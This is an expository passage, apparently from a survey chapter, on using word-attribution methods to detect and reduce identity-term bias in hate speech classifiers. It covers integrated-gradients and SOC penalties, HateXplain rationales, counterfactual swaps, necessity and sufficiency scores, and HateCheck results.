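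## Identity words in hate speech classifiers

Word scores have revealed bias most clearly in classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech. Researchers have also used the scores to reduce this bias by retraining the classifier with a penalty for high scores on identity terms. This often reduces false positives, but the benefit varies a lot between datasets, and an attempt to replicate the best-known result only partly succeeded.

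### A penalty on integrated gradients

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network, an older type of model that detects short word sequences, on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" only 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first prediction to the word "gay". Across the test set, the bias was concentrated in a few terms. The average attribution score was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual" and 0.012 for "lesbian", compared with −0.002 for the average word in the vocabulary.

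Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Liu and Avci added a second term:

*L* = *L*₀ + *λ* Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss, *a*ᵢ is the integrated gradients score of token *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the target for that score. The target is 0 for identity terms. For every other token, it equals the token's current score, so those tokens add nothing to the penalty. The penalty strength *λ* was a million in the final model, so an identity term with a score of only 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, more than the 0.69 added by a prediction of 50%.

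After retraining, the model rated "I am gay" 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. The scores of the identity terms fell to almost zero, but this is weak evidence because the penalty targeted those scores. The predictions on template sentences are better evidence. For these, Liu and Avci calculated Dixon's total gap between the identity terms' error rates and the overall rate. On real comments, they also measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic comments that the model flags).

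| Training method | F1, real comments | Total gap in false positive rates, templates | Total gap in false negative rates, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One special token in place of all identity terms | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on identity terms | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing all identity terms with one token removed the gaps, because the model could no longer tell the groups apart, but it lowered F1 sharply. Giving more weight to comments with identity terms raised the average score of "gay" to 0.353, the opposite of the intended effect. The penalty nearly closed both gaps and slightly improved F1.

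The change on real comments was much smaller. Among those with identity terms, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of comments, and false negatives stayed at about 6%. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that their model disregards identity terms even when someone uses them as insults, and that a person has to write the list of terms. Training took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with a rougher estimate of the integral.

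### Sampling and Occlusion

Plain occlusion tests a word in one sentence only, so an identity term in a hateful comment can score low even if the classifier is biased. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proposed Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which averages the word's effect over many contexts. The method blanks out the words around the target word and uses a language model to fill the gaps with plausible alternatives. It then runs the classifier on each new version twice, once with the target word and once with padding in its place, and averages the differences:

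*φ*(*w*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *s*(*x*ₖ without *w*)]

*K* is the number of versions, *x*ₖ is version *k*, and *s* is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues used 20 versions and resampled the ten nearest words.

The invented classifiers illustrate the benefit. In "Muslims are vile", plain occlusion gave "Muslims" 0.1 in *f*, which flags any mention of Muslims, and 0.8 in *g*, which reacts only to the two words together. Suppose the language model fills the gap with "vile" in one version in five and harmless words in the rest. Using the classifiers' outputs in place of raw scores, SOC gives "Muslims" 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 in *f* and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.16 in *g*, so the biased classifier, *f*, now has the higher score.

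This depends on the language model, which Jin and colleagues trained on the same texts as the classifier. If people in those texts mention a group mostly to attack it, the sampled contexts will be hostile too. If "vile" appeared in four out of five versions, the scores would be 0.22 for *f* and 0.64 for *g*, and the advantage would disappear.

Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the word weights of a simple linear sentiment model. For BERT, SOC scores had a correlation of 0.63 with these weights, and plain occlusion scores had a correlation of 0.22. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every sentence, so this test favours methods that average over contexts. SOC also agreed better than plain occlusion with people's ratings of whole phrases (0.66 against 0.41).

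### A word ranking and 12,500 news articles

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used SOC to look for bias in BERT and then reduce it. They fine-tuned one classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, of which 2,027 were hateful. They fine-tuned another on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, of which 1,059 were hateful.

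To choose the identity terms, they trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 group terms from the words with the highest weights. These include "muslim", "jews", "black", "gay", "women" and "mexican", but also "white", "democrat" and "religion". For Stormfront, they used only the ten of these terms that also ranked high in a linear classifier for that dataset.

SOC scores are local explanations, so Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's scores over the Gab test posts to get a global ranking. The top 20 words for BERT included slurs, but also "muslim", "jews", "islam", "mosques", "mexican" and "homosexuality". The ranking also has odd entries such as "nitrous" and "niro", probably because BERT splits these words into tokens, the first of which also begins a racial slur.

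A high average score doesn't show how often the classifier makes mistakes, so Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 terms in equal proportions. They assumed that none was hate speech, apart from quotations, so accuracy is the share of articles that the classifier doesn't flag. The Gab classifier reached 77.8%, which means it wrongly flagged more than one article in five. One of its false positives was a passage about ethnic hatred between Black Africans.

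Deleting the identity terms from every text is an easy way to reduce such errors. Kennedy and colleagues tested this on the linear classifier by deleting random subsets of the list. As they deleted more terms, accuracy on the news articles rose, but the classifier got worse at finding hate speech on Gab. Hateful posts often name their target, so the terms contain useful information.

### The explanation penalty

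The team's alternative was to leave the words in place and penalise their SOC scores during training:

*L* = *L*₀ + *α* Σ *φ*(*w*)²

The sum covers every listed identity term in the text, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from the explanation method, this is the same as Liu and Avci's penalty with a target of zero. To save time, Kennedy and colleagues reduced SOC to five versions and a five-word window during training. An epoch (one pass through the Gab data) took about 20 minutes, compared with five for ordinary training.

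They also tried a penalty on plain occlusion scores. The invented classifiers suggest why the choice between occlusion and SOC matters. In "Muslims are vile", an occlusion penalty with *α* = 1 would add 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss of *f* and 0.8² = 0.64 to that of *g*, even though *f* is the biased classifier. The SOC penalty, with mostly harmless contexts, would add 0.34 for *f* and 0.03 for *g*. With this penalty, the model can still use an identity term in combination with hostile words, as long as the term has little effect on average.

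All the BERT figures below are averages over ten training runs, in per cent.

| Training method | Gab, F1 | Gab, news accuracy | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, *α* = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC penalty, *α* = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
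| SOC penalty, *α* = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty raised news accuracy from 77.8% to 90.1%, preventing more than half of the wrongful flags. F1 fell by 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Deleting the words had almost the same effect on the news articles but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, mainly because the classifier missed more hateful posts. The weaker penalty improved both news accuracy and F1, though it prevented fewer wrongful flags.

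The gains were smaller on Stormfront, where the test used only 5,000 articles. Ordinary BERT already left 92.3% of them unflagged, and the stronger penalty raised this to 95.4%. This improvement is less certain than the one on Gab because ordinary BERT's accuracy varied by about four points from run to run.

The word ranking changed too. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" fell 773, while "poisoned", "punished" and "infection" entered the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues see this as a shift towards dehumanising and insulting language. That is plausible for "infection", but the neutral word "stayed" also rose 5,606 places into the top 20. Averages for uncommon words depend on only a few posts, so the rank of any single word is weak evidence.

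The news test is also limited because every article contains a term from the list used for the penalty, so the results don't show how the classifier treats groups missing from the list. When Kennedy and colleagues ran each classifier on the other forum's data, the stronger penalty lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2 for the Gab classifier on Stormfront and raised it from 53.8 to 56.8 for the Stormfront classifier on Gab.

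### Repeating the experiment

In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment, largely with the original code. On Gab, their ordinary BERT did worse than Kennedy's, with an F1 of 60.1 and a news accuracy of 70.5%. The weaker SOC penalty raised these to 64.2 and 74.6%, similar to the original gain. They reported no result for the stronger penalty on Gab, so they did not test the rise to 90.1%. On Stormfront, news accuracy was slightly lower with the stronger penalty (90.9%) than without it (91.9%). Purohit and colleagues count the Stormfront improvements among the claims they reproduced, but their figures show an improvement in F1 at most, of 0.4 points.

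Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) compared the SOC penalty with their own method in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, with less favourable results for SOC. They measured bias by the subgroup AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a hateful text higher than a harmless one when both mention the same group. Random guessing would score 50%.

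On template sentences for a set of English texts about women, the SOC penalty raised the subgroup AUC from 71.0% to 78.1%. When the penalty's list of identity terms lacked the relevant ones, the AUC was 68.6%, lower than with no penalty. Even with the full list, F1 on real texts dropped from 69.6 to 57.4. On a set of tweets about many different groups, the penalty reduced the subgroup AUC from 69.4% to 56.2%. An unusually high share of the tweets in that set, 88%, count as hateful, so the classifier was trained on few harmless uses of any word.

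Attanasio and colleagues' own method needs no list. It penalises every token whose attention is concentrated on a few others, which encourages the model to use more of the context. It measures concentration by entropy, *H* = −Σⱼ *a*ⱼ log *a*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token *j*, and entropy is higher when attention is more evenly spread. On the same two datasets, this method reached 80.1% and 74.3%. Attanasio and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but their result with an incomplete list fits the limitation that Liu and Avci described.

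These failures don't rule out explanation penalties in general. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried them on two classification tasks and six datasets. The penalties hardly changed performance on texts like the training data, but sometimes improved it a lot on unfamiliar ones. The study measured performance, while a larger test by Wang and colleagues found that training with explanations can also reduce bias.

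### Human rationales as a training signal

Researchers can show a model which words people relied on, instead of telling it which words to disregard. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab and had three crowd workers label each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers also named the groups that each post targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label, averaging between five and six tokens per post.

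Mathew and colleagues turned these rationales into targets for the model's attention by averaging the workers' highlights and applying the softmax function. If everyone highlights the same single word in a four-word post, a plain softmax gives that word 48% of the attention and each of the others about 17%, though an extra setting can sharpen the contrast. Normal posts have no rationale, so their target is equal attention to every word. Training then penalises the difference between the target and the attention of BERT's classification token in the last layer. The team did the same with the attention layer of a recurrent network.

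They measured bias with three AUCs, each comparing toxic (hateful or offensive) posts with normal ones. They then combined the results for the targeted groups using a formula that weights the worst results most heavily.

| Posts compared | BERT | BERT with rationales | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mention the group | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
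| Only the normal post mentions it | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.662 | 0.636 |
| Only the toxic post mentions it | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.674 |

All three measures improved for BERT, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.8%. Mathew and colleagues conclude that rationales reduce bias on every measure, but the recurrent network got worse on the second comparison, which reveals when harmless posts about a group are wrongly flagged. Scores also differed widely between groups. Even the best model scored only about 0.7 for posts about Asians on the first comparison.

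It is doubtful that BERT improved by learning to use people's reasons, because its attention matched the human rationales less closely after the training than before. The token-level F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411. Part of the gain could come from the equal weights for normal posts, which make the model less likely to focus on an identity term in a harmless text.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They also trained BERT on the HateXplain rationales, but they applied the attention penalty only to hateful and offensive posts and supervised a single attention head. That head agreed far better with the human rationales, scoring 0.539 on a measure of overlapping spans, compared with 0.120 for Mathew's version of BERT. But the AUC for pairs of posts that both mention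 the group was 0.714, lower than the 0.762 that Mathew and colleagues reported for BERT without rationales.

Differences in training could explain the gap between the two studies, so the comparison within the later one is more informative. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised the strength of the penalty from zero to 100, agreement with the rationales rose steeply, but this AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, so more plausible explanations did not make the classifier fairer by this measure. But the model did well at recognising toxic posts about a group, scoring 0.835 on the third comparison, and Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between aspects of fairness.

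Both studies also depend on HateXplain's labels. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts with doubtful labels after examining their model's predictions. Excluding these posts raised F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. Some of that increase is expected when researchers use a model's disagreements with the labels to decide which labels to doubt.

### Finding the words automatically

A hand-written list can omit a group or include words that the classifier treats neutrally. Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, replaced the list with a search that runs during training. Computing SOC scores for the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the search starts with a cheaper measure, the false positive proportion. This is the share of all texts containing a word that the model wrongly flags as hateful:

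FPP = wrongly flagged texts with the word / all texts with the word

A word becomes a candidate if this share stays above 65% in at least seven of the last ten checks. A high share alone is weak evidence, because a harmless word may often appear in the same posts as the word that triggers the flag. The search therefore computes SOC scores for the candidates, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and keeps those that score above 0.45.

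On the Gab data, the search found 12 of Kennedy's 25 terms, including "muslim", "jews", "black" and "gay", and added 20 others. Some name groups missing from the manual list, such as "immigrant", "migrants" and "communist". Others, such as "racist", "nazi" and "terrorist", can be part of an attack but also occur in ordinary political discussion. The search left out "brown" and "race", which had little effect on the classifier.

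The search also missed "homosexual" and "transgender", even though the classifier relied on them. Posts with these words were often hateful, so the classifier produced few false positives despite using the wrong evidence. The search would also miss bias that came from the labels. If annotators had marked harmless posts in African American English as hateful, as Sap's results suggest they may, a classifier that repeated the mistake would appear to be correct.

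Cai and colleagues train the classifier in three stages of 1,000 steps each. The first is ordinary training, during which the search builds its list. The second adds a penalty on the SOC scores of the listed words, but only in texts the model misclassifies. The third removes the penalty. The final classifier had an F1 of 48.0, compared with 48.6 for ordinary training and 44.9 for a penalty based on Kennedy's list. By the end, the model wrongly flagged almost none of the texts with the listed words. Some of this improvement came from flagging fewer posts overall, and recall fell from 59% to 53%. The team did not test the classifier on news articles or other outside texts.

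Cai and colleagues also found that penalising chosen words changes the scores of similar words, which matters for every method that uses such penalties. The SOC scores of "homosexual" and "transgender" fell by more than half although neither was on the automatic list. In another experiment, they penalised only six words, including "muslims", "islam" and "jews". The scores of "muslim", "islamic" and "jewish" also changed, while those of less similar words such as "race" were less affected. BERT represents words with similar meanings by similar vectors, so a penalty on one word also affects words close to it in meaning. This makes gaps in a list less serious, but a penalty on a harmless term could also weaken the model's response to related words that do signal hate.

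### Two methods, different highlights

Each of these repairs starts from one explanation method's scores, and another method might point to different words. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared integrated gradients with SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. The classifier was RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive pre-training, fine-tuned on 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. It classified 94% of the 4,000 test comments correctly, but 92% of them were non-toxic, so a more informative measure is F1 for the toxic label, which was only 0.62.

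SHAP concentrated its scores on a few words, usually insults or emotionally charged terms, while integrated gradients spread them across the comment. In one harmless comment, integrated gradients gave its highest scores to "away", "war" and "to", and a fragment of a web address was also among the top eight. The SHAP scores are easier for a moderator to read. When the classifier wrongly flagged a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton, SHAP attributed the error to a few isolated words. Someone seeing only the integrated gradients scores for such a comment might conclude that the classifier was responding to the whole context.

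The evidence for this contrast is thin. Dhara and Sheth rely on a handful of examples, and the detailed scores they present for the two methods come from different comments. They did not measure faithfulness, so the study does not show which method describes the classifier better. They also did not test whether a highlighted word was necessary for the label (replacing it would change the label) or sufficient (it would produce the same label in other contexts).

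## Whether a word is necessary or sufficient for the verdict

A high score for "women" in "I hate women" could mean that the word is necessary for the verdict, so replacing it would change the verdict. It could also mean that the word is sufficient, so it would trigger the same verdict in almost any sentence. Hate speech is usually defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. "Women" should therefore be necessary for the label, since "I hate oranges" should pass, but not sufficient, since "I met two women" is harmless. In the biased toy classifier, by contrast, "Muslims" was sufficient for a toxic verdict but not necessary, because "vile" was enough without it.

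### Swapping names and groups

The simplest test replaces a word with another of the same kind and measures the change in the output. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tried this with the names of famous people. Their toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. For a larger test, they took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial people. The sensitivity to a name *n* is the average change it causes:

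ScoreSens(*n*) = average over comments *x* of [*f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*)]

Here *x*ₙ is comment *x* with the name inserted. Some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The effects on single comments were larger, with a comment's highest and lowest scores differing by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. Depending on the threshold, 10% to 40% of the comments labeled toxic before or after a name swap changed label.

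Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that swapping one name for another should sometimes change the sentiment score, as with "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". They argue that a trend in the scores across many varied comments is still a sign of bias.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, swapped identity terms instead of names. Their classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They averaged the absolute change over all possible swaps, which is a version of the individual unfairness measure:

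Gap(*x*) = average over swapped versions *x′* of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|

For short, harmless comments the gap was 0.140. Training a model with a penalty on the difference between the scores of a comment and its swapped version reduced the gap to 0.002 at the strongest setting, and overall performance stayed the same. For identity terms left out of the training, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

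The retrained model also missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. Garg and colleagues judged that swapping the identity term could legitimately change the label in 27 of the 83. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult but "That's so straight" is not, so a model that treats them alike will misclassify one of them.

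Swapping one group for another cannot show whether a group word is necessary. "I hate women" and "I hate Muslims" are both hate speech, so a good classifier flags both. A classifier that flags every sentence with the word "hate" also flags both. To tell the two classifiers apart, a test has to replace the group word with a word that doesn't name a group, such as "oranges".

Swaps also need a baseline, because some models change their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the generative model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that alters the same share of the text. Qwen3-32B still showed gender bias in this comparison when it decided whether a biography described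 a professor or a nurse, but gender swaps changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

### Two probabilities for each word

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, gave every word two scores instead of one. Suppose a classifier *f* gives the text *x* the verdict *y*, and the word at position *i* is *a*. Let *c* be a text similar to *x*, *a′* a different word, and *y′* the opposite verdict. Then

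Necessity = P(*f*(*c* with *a′* at position *i*) = *y′*, given that *c* has *a* there and *f*(*c*) = *y*)

Sufficiency = P(*f*(*c* with *a* at position *i*) = *y*, given that *c* has *a′* there and *f*(*c*) = *y′*)

The necessity of "women" for a flag is how often flagged texts that contain the word lose the flag when another word replaces it. Its sufficiency is how often the classifier flags previously unflagged texts without the word after it is inserted. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) uses similar definitions. In its film-review example, the sufficiency of "not" for a negative verdict is the chance that adding it turns a positive review negative.

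Testing each word separately in many similar texts would take too long, so Balkır and colleagues change several words at once and use each new version to score more than one word. To estimate the necessity of "women", they blank out random sets of words that include it, fill the gaps with a language model and count how often the flag disappears. They weight each version in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of words replaced, so versions in which little else has changed count most.

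To measure sufficiency, the method blanks out sets of words other than "women" and compares the classifier's average verdict with a baseline prediction. In a text of *n* words, a version with *k* words blanked out has weight 1/(*n* − *k*) in the average, so a version that keeps only "women" from the original counts most.

Three hypothetical classifiers show what the two scores can distinguish. In each example, the language model always fills the gaps with harmless text, the baseline is zero, and every possible set of words from "I hate women" is used once.

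| The classifier flags | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred of a group | 1 | 0.25 |
| Any mention of women | 1 | 1 |
| Any text with the word "hate" | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Necessity distinguishes the first classifier from the third, and sufficiency distinguishes the first from the second. The third classifier ignores "women", but the word still has a necessity of 0.36 because some versions replace "hate" at the same time. The four versions without "women" have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, which total 7/3. The flag disappears in the two that also lose "hate", so the necessity is (1/2 + 1/3) ÷ (7/3) ≈ 0.36.

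### Filling the gaps with harmless text

Filling the gaps with real words avoids the problems of deletion and masking. BERT can supply such words, but it predicts the hidden word correctly about half the time, so it would often put "women" back. Balkır and colleagues instead used a version of the early generative model GPT-2 that fills each gap with one to seven tokens.

The model that generates the replacement text was trained only on 130,430 texts that people had labelled harmless, taken from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news sites. A model also trained on hateful texts might surround "Muslims" with an attack, a weakness that Sampling and Occlusion shares. The word would then look sufficient for the flag, even though the attack triggered it. When the replacement text is harmless, a flag is more likely to come from the word itself.

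A user can also read the new sentences to decide whether to trust the scores. For hateful statements, the model produced replacements such as "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying", which cover a wider range of alternatives than a list of other groups would.

### HateCheck

To find out whether the scores revealed real biases, Balkır and colleagues needed sentences with known labels, which they took from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). This test suite has 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, each of which checks one ability of a classifier. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants".

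Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote most of the texts as templates and inserted terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked every text, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The team removed the other texts and any made from the same templates.

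The suite exposed faults that ordinary test data can miss. A BERT classifier trained on a common set of tweets correctly labelled only 21% of neutral statements about groups. It got 35% of the template texts about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Jigsaw's Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group but wrongly flagged more than four in five texts that denounced hate speech. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness, because the texts are short and artificial.

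### Scores and false alarms in six classifiers

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, which are named after their first authors. Founta and Davidson are the Twitter datasets in which Sap's team found dialect bias, and Vidgen consists of Reddit posts. For each dataset, one classifier learned to flag only hate speech and the other any kind of abuse.

They calculated necessity and sufficiency for the group word in 120 openly hateful HateCheck sentences, half about women and half about Muslims, using only the sentences that the classifier had flagged. They also calculated the average SHAP and LIME scores. Separately, they measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive statements about the same groups, using about 45 sentences per group.

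| Classifier | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | False alarms, harmless mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | Women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 2% |
| | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Women | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 0.011 | 2% |
| | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | Women | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.021 | 2% |
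| | Muslims | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 31% |
| | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | Women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 36% |
| | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Women | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.045 | 42% |
| | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

Sufficiency corresponded well to the rate of false alarms. In the Founta hate classifier, sufficiency was 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women", and the classifier flagged 78% of harmless statements about Muslims but only 2% of those about women. Necessity was similar for the two words, so it did not reflect this difference.

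SHAP was less reliable. It gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta abuse classifier (0.39) and the Davidson abuse classifier (0.37), although the first produced false alarms in 78% of cases and the second in 22%. Their sufficiency scores were clearly different, at 0.82 and 0.41. LIME gave "Muslims" a score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also had a false alarm rate of 78%.

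Across the twelve rows of the table, the correlation with the false alarm rate is 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. Twelve rows are too few for a firm ranking, and they are not independent, because each dataset and each group appears in several of them.

Sufficiency also succeeds partly because replacing everything except "Muslims" with harmless text produces something close to a harmless statement about Muslims, which is what the HateCheck test contains. Someone who already has such statements can run the classifier on them directly, with much less computation. The score is more useful when there is no suitable test set, or when a moderator wants to understand a particular verdict.

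Low necessity should indicate a different fault, which is that the classifier reacts to hostile language regardless of its target. The classifiers with the lowest and highest average necessity for the two groups fit this expectation. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest, flagged 37% of hostile statements about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while the Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest, flagged none.

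Between these extremes, the pattern is weaker. Necessity was almost the same in the Davidson and Vidgen abuse classifiers, but the Davidson classifier flagged 28% of the insults and threats aimed at individuals, and the Vidgen classifier flagged 61%. HateCheck labels such texts non-hateful, so flagging them is an error for a hate speech classifier but correct for a classifier of general abuse.

Balkır and colleagues also expected group words to be less necessary for abuse than for hate speech, since abuse can target anyone. This held in five of six comparisons. The exception was "women" in the Davidson classifiers, where necessity rose from 0.58 for hate to 0.82 for abuse. The 0.58 figure may come from few sentences, because it covers only the hateful statements that the classifier flagged, and the BERT model trained on the same tweets did badly on sentences about women in the original HateCheck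 study.

### What the estimates leave out

The practical estimates drop part of the formal definitions. The definition of necessity counts only texts that the classifier still flags just before the word changes, but the estimate also counts versions that the classifier stopped flagging because another word was replaced, which raises the scores of unimportant words. In "These women disgust me so much", the Founta hate classifier's necessity scores were 0.99 for "women" and 0.96 for "disgust", but also about 0.5 for "so" and "much". A necessity score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of the filler words around it.

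Sufficiency is estimated without checking that the text was unflagged before the word was added. Harmless replacements make it likely that the text was unflagged, but an insult left over from the original sentence can cause the classifier to keep flagging it, which raises the sufficiency score of a neutral word beside the insult.

The quality of the replacements was mixed and got worse when there were more gaps to fill. This matters most for sufficiency, which gives the greatest weight to versions with the most replaced words. Balkır and colleagues checked their results by repeating the calculation with BERT's masking token. Sufficiency changed by no more than 0.01 and necessity fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19, but the main patterns remained. Masking is faster, though it produces no readable sentences for a user to inspect and works only for models that have a masking token.

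Computing time is another obstacle. Generating the 66,120 new versions of the 120 sentences took about six hours on a four-core processor, or three minutes per sentence. The team could reuse the versions for all six classifiers, but a website could not generate new versions of every comment it removes.

The experiment also covered only two of HateCheck's seven groups, and only in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides suitable test sentences in ten other languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds Southeast Asian languages for which little data exists. Each language would still need its own infilling model and enough harmless text to train it.

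### Later uses of the idea

In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, the same four researchers (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) later turned from single words to broader ideas. They asked whether describing a group in very negative terms is sufficient for an abusive verdict across a set of texts, and noted that combining scores for single predictions is impractical on a large scale. One of their tests used HateCheck statements such as "[group] are disgusting" and denouncements such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". All three classifiers flagged most of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds, and one of the classifiers barely separated the two.

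In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) applied the two scores to larger pieces of input, such as a client's age or a risky passage in a prompt. They asked eight generative models for decisions and for the three factors that had mattered most. Ranking those factors by necessity often gave a different order from ranking them by sufficiency. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35 when the models chose a financial adviser, and 0.38 to 0.87 when they rated the risk of a prompt.

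Necessity scores also depended on what replaced the factor. In a comparison of two models, the top factor's average necessity was 0.62 when Pawar and colleagues substituted a contrasting value and 0.53 when they blanked the factor out. A necessity score therefore needs a description of what replaced the word, just as an integrated gradients score needs its baseline.

Simple swaps are still useful for current models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four generative models 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven different groups. For every template, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95% on the full suite. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than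 the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless, but not the same sentence about trans people.

The swaps also corrected a misleading result. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups.

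## Bias by gender, nationality, politics and author

Word scores can also show whether a classifier responds to political vocabulary, to gendered words such as "she", or to the identity of a text's author. The evidence for such biases is uneven. Some cases rest on two or three example texts, others on a ranking of words over a whole dataset, and only a few on experiments in which researchers changed one thing and measured the effect.

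### Political leaning

A politically one-sided classifier could distort the debate on a website if moderators see the most hateful-looking comments first. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) deliberately built one-sided classifiers. They kept the 5,147 of 15,567 German tweets that annotators had labelled offensive. They replaced the rest with tweets from radical left-wing networks, radical right-wing networks or a politically neutral sample, with the same mix of topics, and counted all the replacements as non-offensive.

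The classifier trained on neutral tweets reached an F1 of 84.8%, the left-wing one 83.1% and the right-wing one 78.7%. Each figure averages 30 test results, and the offensive tweets were the same throughout. This controlled comparison shows that the political slant of the data affects performance, but not that right-wing data do more harm. Wich and colleagues point out that the offensive tweets may include a lot of right-wing hate speech, which would be hard to tell apart from the right-wing tweets they counted as harmless. Each classifier was also tested on harmless tweets from its own political source, so the right-wing classifier may have had the hardest test.

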